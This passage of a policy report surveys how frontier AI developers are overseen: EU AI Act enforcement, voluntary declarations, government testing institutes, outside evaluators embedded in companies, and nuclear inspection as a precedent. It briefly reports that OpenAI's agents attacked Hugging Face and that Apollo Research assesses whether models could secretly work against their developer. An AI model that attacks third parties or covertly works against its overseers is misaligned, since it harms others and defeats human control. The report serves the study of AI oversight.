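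Staffing could become the main constraint, because the EU oversees companies directly and its workload will grow with every new developer that sells there. The AI Office added 38 people for the start of enforcement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

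The Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on a model and suspect its developer of breaking the rules. These channels may matter a great deal for supervising foreign developers, whose offices EU staff rarely see. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. Article 92 covers access to a model but does not mention entry to a company's premises, so placing teams there would probably need the companies' consent or a new law.

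### How far market access reaches

The Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A foreign developer generally has to appoint a representative in the EU, whom the Office can deal with under EU law. The main pressure to comply is that a developer that defies the Commission could lose its European customers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the Commission can also fine a company just for refusing an information request. These powers give the EU a legal right to information about American and Chinese models.

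The AI Office's right to see models is much weaker for those a company keeps to itself. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's guidelines count internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. But a developer in California that trained a model solely to speed up its own AI research could use it to build several generations of successors, and the AI Office might have no right to see any of these models until one went on sale in Europe.

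Other parts of the Act suggest the opposite. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, states that systemic-risk models should always remain subject to the relevant duties. The summer's incidents happened during internal testing, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That would be easier to argue for a model already on sale at the time than for one the company had never released.

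A developer can also stay out of the EU market. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. A company that withdraws loses sales, but its withdrawal also deprives European businesses of a product and the AI Office of most of its leverage, and people elsewhere can still use the model to harm Europeans. A total ban would therefore hurt both sides, and the EU can threaten one most credibly when a company's models have close substitutes. Even developers that stay can be slow to cooperate. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU waited three months for access to that model.

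Washington can interfere more directly. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has been dictating which companies may use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If the administration barred a model from Europe, the Commission would have no sales to restrict. Trump has also accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal investigations to raise tensions further. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups, by contrast, have urged EU leaders to back full enforcement.

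### The burden on new entrants

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked the Commission to delay the Act by two years because they found its rules unclear and overlapping. Large American developers can afford compliance staff more easily than young companies, so rules meant to restrain the leaders could protect them from competition. The Commission kept to its timetable for general-purpose models, and Mistral signed the Code.

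Most young companies never face the strictest duties. For example, training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold for those duties. Its developer would have to provide documentation, a copyright policy and a training-data summary. If the model were free and open-source, the developer could skip most of the documentation, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). A company that adapts someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases.

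A new competitor gets less relief once it trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The open-source exemption no longer applies, and the developer has the same four duties as OpenAI even if, like Mistral, it is well behind the frontier. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is a larger share of turnover for companies below €500 million. A developer with €100 million in sales could in theory be fined 15% of them. However, the Act requires fines to be proportionate, and the Commission may never come close to that maximum.

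The Commission could ease the burden on developers behind the frontier by raising the computation threshold, which would also keep its own caseload down as more companies pass the current one. But it would then have to designate capable models below the new threshold one at a time and defend each decision, instead of relying on a number that developers can calculate before training starts.

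## Declarations signed by governments and companies, from Seoul to the proposed Manchester Compact

The EU can make demands of foreign developers because they want to sell there. Other governments have tried the easier approach of inviting companies to sign a declaration, often alongside the governments themselves. This can bring in companies from any country without a treaty or a new law, but a company that breaks its promise usually faces nothing worse than criticism.

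### What companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments contain the most specific promises of this kind. Sixteen companies signed them at Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, the original sixteen by February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for severe risks that the company would consider intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below them. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if no safeguard could keep it below the thresholds.

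This promise is formally a restriction, the most demanding of a forum's four tasks. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so it could keep the promise by choosing a threshold it never expects to reach.

The commitments created no body to check compliance, so outsiders have had to do it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, listed twelve companies with published frameworks in its 2025 review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ten were among the first sixteen signatories. Z.ai, the only Chinese company in that first group, was not on the list. xAI met the February deadline with a draft and finished it in August.

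Companies that publish a framework may also fail to keep to it. TIME reported in August 2025 that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises on transparency, because it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing safety test results at the same time. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

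The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which began under Japan's presidency in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental policy body, opened a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a questionnaire on matters such as how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations reported in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

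The common questions make it easier to compare companies, but each company writes its own answers and no inspector checks them. A developer could describe a careful review process that its staff routinely skip, and readers would not know.

### The September statement and the Paris call

Governments returned to declarations after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a statement, published in full in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The European Commission and leaders and ministers from 21 countries signed it, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore.

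No company signed. The governments called on developers to accept mandatory testing before release and to give outside experts enough access to judge the risks. They also proposed that governments agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. Most ambitiously, they proposed that members of the United Nations (UN) consider a new institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crossed an agreed capability threshold.

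Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding, names no thresholds and creates no agency. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Apart from the EU, which already had its own law, the governments asking for mandatory tests therefore had little power to impose them on the leading developers.

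Seven weeks later, on 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together a different group of about 50 politicians, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The meeting followed up on talks between leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Evian in June. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked there for an international forum to establish accepted standards for testing, according to SecurityWeek. The Paris meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which companies and governments signed together.

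Ten companies signed, according to the official list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026): Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Libnanews (2026) gives the figure as seven, which comes from a communiqué by the Élysée, the French presidency. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), seven is the number of companies whose executives took part in the meeting.

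Six states signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan, but Japan only attended, as did Britain and Sierra Leone. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical cooperation but stressed that states could supervise models in different ways. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also took part. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan noted that no official EU representatives attended. The EU was the only authority that could already fine most of the companies present for unsafe practices.

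The Paris signatories made promises in three areas:

- Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, and publish the non-sensitive results in a shared public repository.
- Developers will disclose their models' known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate them and build in ways to shut them down. Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.
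- Both will improve early warnings about serious incidents, and they will study whether to set up a dedicated international mechanism. Governments also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The commitment on compliance may matter more than any of these. The signatories commit to follow safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities" throughout a model's life, under those authorities' oversight. This includes development before a model goes on sale, where the reach of the EU's AI Act is in dispute. But each state decides what the standards require, and if a developer's home state has set none, it is unclear what the company has promised to follow.

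The official texts also differ slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that need quick results, but the Canadian version omits it. Neither version specifies who would do the verifying. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) classes the document as a diplomatic statement, and the Élysée's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions.

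CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the Paris Call is too weak, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the signatories did not agree on shared limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign. Epoch AI's September scores put only two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, within three months of the best model. The call covers both, but no others among the ten developers within a year of the best model. The Seoul commitments cover six of those ten.

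### The Manchester Compact

Britain signed neither of the autumn declarations and is planning one of its own. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The Associated Press (2026) reports that he wants members to sign a "Manchester compact" at their summit that November, and to keep humans in control "at every level" of AI development. He has also offered the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

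The G20's membership suits this purpose better than the Paris group's because it includes the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia, the home countries of every company that Epoch AI found above 10^25 FLOP in 2025. Governments could use the compact to make promises about their own developers, which would be a form of indirect oversight.

The same membership makes an agreement harder to reach. The G20 works by consensus and has no power to enforce what its leaders sign. President Trump dismissed international guardrails in September, saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The other members could go ahead without him, as they did in 2025, when they adopted a declaration at the Johannesburg summit despite an American boycott. But a compact without the United States would leave out six of the ten developers that are within a year of the frontier.

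### Two American arrangements

The US government prefers to have American companies police themselves. The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", though it has no legal force. Auditors could make the accord more useful than the Hiroshima questionnaire, because they would see records that a company does not publish. That would depend largely on who chose the auditors and whether anyone outside the company could read their findings.

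Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also reportedly plan a permanent body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to start by early 2027. Stan (2026) describes the plan in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, citing the news site The Information, but had not verified it independently. The authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration.

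Their model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and can fine or expel them. Expulsion is a serious threat because US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator, approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

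The planned AI authority would have neither of these supports. A developer that disliked a ruling could resign and keep training models, unless customers, insurers or investors insisted on membership. The founders would also write standards for their competitors. Small developers might reasonably suspect that costly tests were meant to keep them out, and no government agency would review the rules on their behalf.

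The table compares the seven arrangements as they stood in early December 2026. The signatory lists for the September statement and the Paris call are those published when each was launched.

| Arrangement | States | Companies | Notable absentees | Promises or demands | Checks | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Hosts only: South Korea, UK | 16, later 20 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | Publish a safety framework; hold back models that safeguards cannot make safe enough | None built in | None |
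| Hiroshima reporting framework, February 2025 | G7 | 20 organisations in the first round | China | Answer public questions about managing risks | None on accuracy | None |
| September statement, 2026 | 21, plus the European Commission | None | US, China, UK, France, Japan, India | Asks for mandatory testing, shared incident reports and a possible UN institution | None yet | None |
| Paris call, November 2026 | 6 | 10 | US, China, UK, Japan; Google, Meta | Common evaluations, incident warnings, ways to shut models down | Outside evaluators; no body to monitor compliance | None stated |
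| Manchester Compact, proposed for November 2027 | Intended for the G20 | Undecided | Unknown; Trump opposes international guardrails | Human control of AI development | Undecided | Undecided |
| White House accord, September 2026 | US | 6 | Microsoft; all foreign developers | Internal controls, a board committee | Outside auditor | None in law |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned | None | 3 founders | Meta, xAI; all foreign developers | Standards for testing and reporting incidents | Certified auditors | Not set out |

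### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

Companies that want to go further than testing and reporting run into antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. In September, Dario Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, were among several technology leaders who called for AI development to slow, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Each of them can slow down his own company, but they would take on legal risk if they agreed to do it together.

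In the United States, the main rule on agreements between competitors is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as fixing prices or cutting output, as illegal without asking whether they did any good. For most others, courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefits to it. A promise by three developers to delay their next models for six months could look like an agreement to cut output. Executives who are convicted can go to prison, and customers who sue successfully can recover three times their losses.

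Arguing that the delay protects the public may not help. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The court held that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

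The White House's approval would not remove the antitrust risk either. In a 1940 case about petrol prices, the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune just because federal officials had known of their scheme and let it continue. The accord's controls and audits probably carry little risk, because they do not require anyone to produce less. A pause that the companies added informally, with the president's approval, would be much harder to defend.

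Sharing technical information about accidents is legally safer, and courts usually accept private safety standards if the process is fair and open. But a shared standard can limit how much safety companies offer. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers could likewise agree on a weak test so that none of them has to pay for a better one.

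To reduce the antitrust risk, the companies can ask the US Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan, though a letter does not stop private lawsuits. They can also lobby together for a law, which American courts generally protect even when the law would reduce competition. Congress could exempt their agreement, or order the slowdown itself, which would make an agreement unnecessary. Courts have shielded some conduct in the securities industry, where FINRA operates, from antitrust claims because a federal regulator supervises it closely. By dropping federal oversight from their plan, the three AI companies may have weakened both their best legal defence and their authority's power over its members.

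An American antitrust exemption would not be enough for a pause that also included Chinese or European developers, because their own competition authorities would have to accept it too. A small-group forum could help by having each home state impose the same limit on its own companies by law.

### The United Nations as the universal alternative

All of these arrangements leave out most of the countries where people use the models. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies that are open to all member states.

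The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer. The panel summarises research on AI's risks and benefits in an annual report, but may not tell governments which policies to adopt. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting for governments, companies and researchers. The resolution scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

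Neither body can inspect a developer, set a binding standard or order a company to stop. They are useful because they give countries with no AI industry the same evidence as the leading powers and a place to object. A health ministry in Kenya, for example, could use the panel's reports to decide what to ask of a supplier, without relying on the supplier's account.

The September signatories proposed an institution with a much stronger mandate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea, but members would have to negotiate the institution's thresholds, powers and access to companies. The United States and China would also have to accept it before its inspectors could enter their developers' offices.

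### Do cheap promises lead to law?

One explanation for the number of declarations is that signing requires little of the signatories. At the Paris summit in February 2025, 58 countries signed a text in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The governments' declaration at Seoul the year before had only eleven signatories, including the EU. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes the Paris text as very short. China signed it, but might not have if it had required anything of Chinese developers.

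Some governments and companies have refused to sign even declarations that carry no penalties. Britain refused in 2025 partly because it found the text too vague about global governance and national security, and the United States reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and diversity. The Paris call of 2026 began with only six states, and Google and Meta declined to sign. Signing must still carry some risk, because journalists and legislators can hold a company to a public promise, as Google found in 2025, and US regulators can sometimes treat a broken promise to consumers as a deceptive practice.

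Supporters of declarations reply that voluntary promises establish norms that legislators later turn into law. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are good evidence for this. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories for a safety framework similar to those companies promised in Seoul. California, home to several of the leading developers, passed SB 53 in September 2025. Since January 2026, the law has required large frontier developers to publish such a framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

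Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a framework in 2023, so the Seoul summit spread a practice that already existed. California's SB 53 adopted only part of the Seoul promise. Under the law, a company still chooses its own risk thresholds, and there is no equivalent of the pledge to abandon a model that safeguards cannot make safe enough. Legislators seem to find it easier to require companies to publish their frameworks than to require them to stop work on a model.

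Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to anything in the Paris call, but he thought it would fail, as earlier voluntary promises had, unless regulators followed it up. His criticism is compatible with the argument about norms, since both depend on a legislature passing laws later. The declarations are most useful as drafts of those laws, and their promises on outside evaluation and incident reports are specific enough for a parliament to start from.

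That route is least promising for China, whose government signed neither of the autumn declarations. Of the four Chinese developers within a year of the frontier, only Z.ai made the Seoul commitments.

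## Government AI institutes and outside evaluators

The Paris call asks developers to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models. Government institutes already test many leading models before release, and since October 2026 a few private organisations have had staff working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers grant almost all of this access voluntarily, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand access.

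### The network of institutes

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, but the network has no authority over developers. In December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

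China was not a founding member of the network. Chinese research institutions formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. Of the ten developers within a year of the frontier, six are based in a founding member country and four in China.

In its early exercises, the network tested whether different teams would get the same results from the same model. British, American and Singaporean experts led the first, using Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, and found that small differences in method could change the scores. A second exercise covered ten languages and showed that people and automated graders sometimes disagreed about whether an answer was safe. Governments would need to agree on testing and grading methods before using each other's results to enforce a rule.

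The British and American institutes also jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model completed 90% of the cybersecurity tasks for non-experts but only 36% of the apprentice-level tasks. The institutes ran the same tests on an older Sonnet and two OpenAI models for comparison.

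In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute compared the cyber capabilities of open-weight and closed models. It matched each open model with closed models of similar ability and measured the time between their releases. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

The US institute put the same DeepSeek model about eight months behind, but it tested a wider range of skills, so both findings may be right. Neither institute needed DeepSeek's permission, because anyone can download the model's weights. If Chinese developers keep their best models to themselves, as Anthropic says they now do, foreign institutes will lose this way of checking them.

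### Access by permission

The UK institute cannot compel a company to share a model. Major developers give it access before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The US centre reached similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, covering tests before and after release. By August 2026 it was also working with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*.

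Early access can also help the developer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the US centre with finding two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

Events in September 2026 showed how easily Britain could lose this access. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 without giving access to any organisation outside the United States. The White House then reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold further models from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official explained the request by saying "they're American companies".

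*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days and notes that Britain would need new legislation to compel companies to share models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that testing would continue, but said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

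Britain spends far more on testing than the United States. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the UK institute's annual budget at about £66 million, and the government announced a further £120 million in October, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The US centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff.

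Congress may increase the US centre's funding. A bill would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

The US centre is also less independent than its technical reputation might suggest. The White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026, and his successor resigned three months into the job. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. By November the centre still had no permanent leader, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that its staff were answering to the White House.

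The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, cannot itself block a model. Transformer found that the centre's evaluations apparently had little influence on the Commerce Department's decision in June to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Other governments that relied on the centre's findings would see only what the White House chose to release.

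### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

In October, Anthropic began giving outside evaluators employee-level access, starting with six people from METR, a nonprofit that had reviewed companies' safety frameworks. They have company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or, generally, the design of the models.

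Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access, and METR's six evaluators have the highest. Evaluators at the top two levels can publish without Anthropic's approval, though those at the middle level receive less information. Those at the lowest level do narrower work and need Anthropic's consent to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

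OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that these organisations can use some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. The table shows what each evaluator does.

| Evaluator | Developer | Task | Announced length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
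| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Ongoing | No company veto; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | One review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developer | Four months | Two reports, subject to redactions |
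| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in one large training run | Not stated | Subject to redactions |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Assess OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks | No public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Study models' internal workings during training | Not stated | Some findings; mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's programme does not fulfil Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read staff messages on Slack, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before holding substantive conversations with employees the company has not approved. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

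The thezvi newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check was the first job in Anthropic's description of an embedded evaluator.

OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards yet for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). It also said evaluators could ask to speak to other employees. But OpenAI had recently fired three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said the company was quietly retreating from Altman's promise. The firings could make other employees warier of speaking to evaluators.

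### The waiting period in Amodei's plan

In his November essay, Amodei proposes turning some of these voluntary arrangements into American law. Developers would have to assess the risks of advanced models before training them or using them internally. Independent testers would then examine the models, and the government could block any it judged unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. If developers had to pass these tests before releasing a model, the requirement would amount to a licence.

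The essay also proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. An agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which also describes a 14-day version Anthropic has voluntarily adopted. Anthropic's rule applies to new models that advance the frontier and exempts safety research.

Suppose a company finished training such a model on 1 March. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, the model could help build its successor from 15 March, whereas a 90-day rule would make the company wait until 30 May. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations of self-improving models a year, compared with 26 under the 14-day rule. The longer wait would give people more time to find a model's faults before it could pass them on to its successor.

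To check whether the company had kept to the waiting period, an evaluator would need internal records of which models had worked on which research, because testing a model before its release would not show this. Embedded evaluators would therefore be well placed to do the check.

Critics disagree about whether the plan is too strong or too weak. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, argues that it would give the regulator too much power and let the leading developers write rules that keep competitors out. US Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI that is too powerful for people to control, because he thinks slowing its development would not be enough.

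### Independence and secrecy

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that evaluators can stay independent while they work at a company's invitation. He expects poorly paid evaluators to look for jobs at the companies they examine, and well-paid ones to depend on the industry's money.

 

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But Karpf points out that the law requires bank examiners to be there, and a bank cannot send them away.

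Under Anthropic's conditions, its evaluators must have relevant expertise, sufficient access, freedom to publish, and financial and operational independence from the company, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR can also publicly criticise Anthropic's redactions if it does not reveal what they cover. These terms make it harder for the company to hide an unfavourable finding, but it still chooses its evaluators and could end the arrangement.

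It is not clear who pays for all this work. METR has said it took no payment from developers for earlier evaluations, though it accepted free model access and computing credits. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published the full financial terms of its new arrangements. Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire declined.

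Developers also have reason to worry about confidentiality, because an evaluator may work for several competing companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's team at Anthropic cannot share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits information to a closed internal group. These precautions matter because METR is a target for attackers. It disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an access key earlier in the year, though the key was only for public models.

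Governments raise a harder problem, since their officials may have a duty to use what they learn for national advantage. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain could act as an honest broker because its institute belongs to neither AI superpower. But the White House was reluctant to let even a close ally test American models first. It would probably resist Chinese inspectors much more strongly, and Beijing might see a British institute that depends on American goodwill as biased.

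### How many developers could they cover?

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He still considers the METR arrangement a real step forward, but thinks Anthropic should add evaluators as its models become more capable.

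Embedding evaluators in all ten developers that are within a year of the frontier would take 60 people, even at six per company. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI together provide twelve, in addition to the smaller or undisclosed teams from the other organisations. No comparable arrangement is publicly known at the other eight developers.

The government institutes could cover more companies by running shorter tests. If the UK institute spent its whole regular budget on testing ten developers, divided equally, it would have £6.6 million for each. On the same basis, the US centre would have $1 million. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. At that salary, the US centre could hire two or three people per developer, with little left for computing.

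The number of models may strain evaluators before the number of companies does. Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them on 22 September, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If an assessment as long as Apollo's had begun when Google released the first of those four, it would have had about three months left when the last one came out.

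## Nuclear suppliers and uranium enrichment plants

An evaluator inside an AI company has to see enough to check the company's claims without passing its methods to a competitor. Inspectors at uranium enrichment plants had the same problem in the 1970s, and six governments worked out a compromise that inspectors still use. Two formerly rival countries also inspect each other's nuclear plants, and a group of nuclear supplier states has grown from seven members to 48.

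### Why enrichment plants are hard to inspect

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5%. A centrifuge plant raises that share by spinning uranium gas in fast cylinders, which push the slightly heavier uranium-238 towards the wall. Each centrifuge separates the isotopes only a little, so the plant links many centrifuges in chains called cascades.

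Enrichment plants pose a weapons risk because their operators can reconnect the pipes between the machines to produce the uranium a bomb needs, which is enriched to around 90%. According to *Profile of World Uranium Enrichment Programs* (Laughter, 2007), specialists generally agree that obtaining this material is the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon. The industry measures enrichment work in separative work units (SWU), and it takes roughly 5,000 SWU to turn natural uranium into enough material for one bomb. In 2007, the plant at Almelo in the Netherlands could supply 3.5 million SWU a year, in principle enough for 700 bombs.

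The centrifuge's design is also a trade secret. Few companies can build a rotor that spins fast enough for years without breaking, so an inspector who studied one closely could help a competitor, or a government that wanted nuclear weapons. The companies that owned the technology therefore preferred to keep inspectors entirely out of the cascade halls, where the centrifuges run.

That put them in conflict with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries without nuclear weapons keep their promise under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to make any. In an oral history from PNNL, a US national laboratory, a former IAEA official recalls that Almelo refused to let his inspectors into the hall. They could work outside it, but from there they could not rule out that the plant was enriching uranium further than it declared.

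### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

In November 1980, six states with centrifuge technology began a project to negotiate a common approach to safeguards at centrifuge enrichment plants. The six were Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany. The IAEA and Euratom, the European body that inspects civil nuclear material, also took part. The negotiations took two and a half years, according to Menzel's report *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, which is based on the project's own text.

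The United States thought inspectors should look for undeclared material and activities as well as check what a country had declared. West Germany and Japan disagreed. The negotiators left the purpose of inspections unresolved and concentrated on what an inspector would do in the cascade hall.

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands jointly owned Urenco, the company that ran the Almelo plant, and tried to negotiate as one, but even these close partners quarrelled. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) uses government documents to show that by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors. Walker thinks the three-way ownership may have slowed the talks but was still worth having, because it discouraged any owner from misusing the technology.

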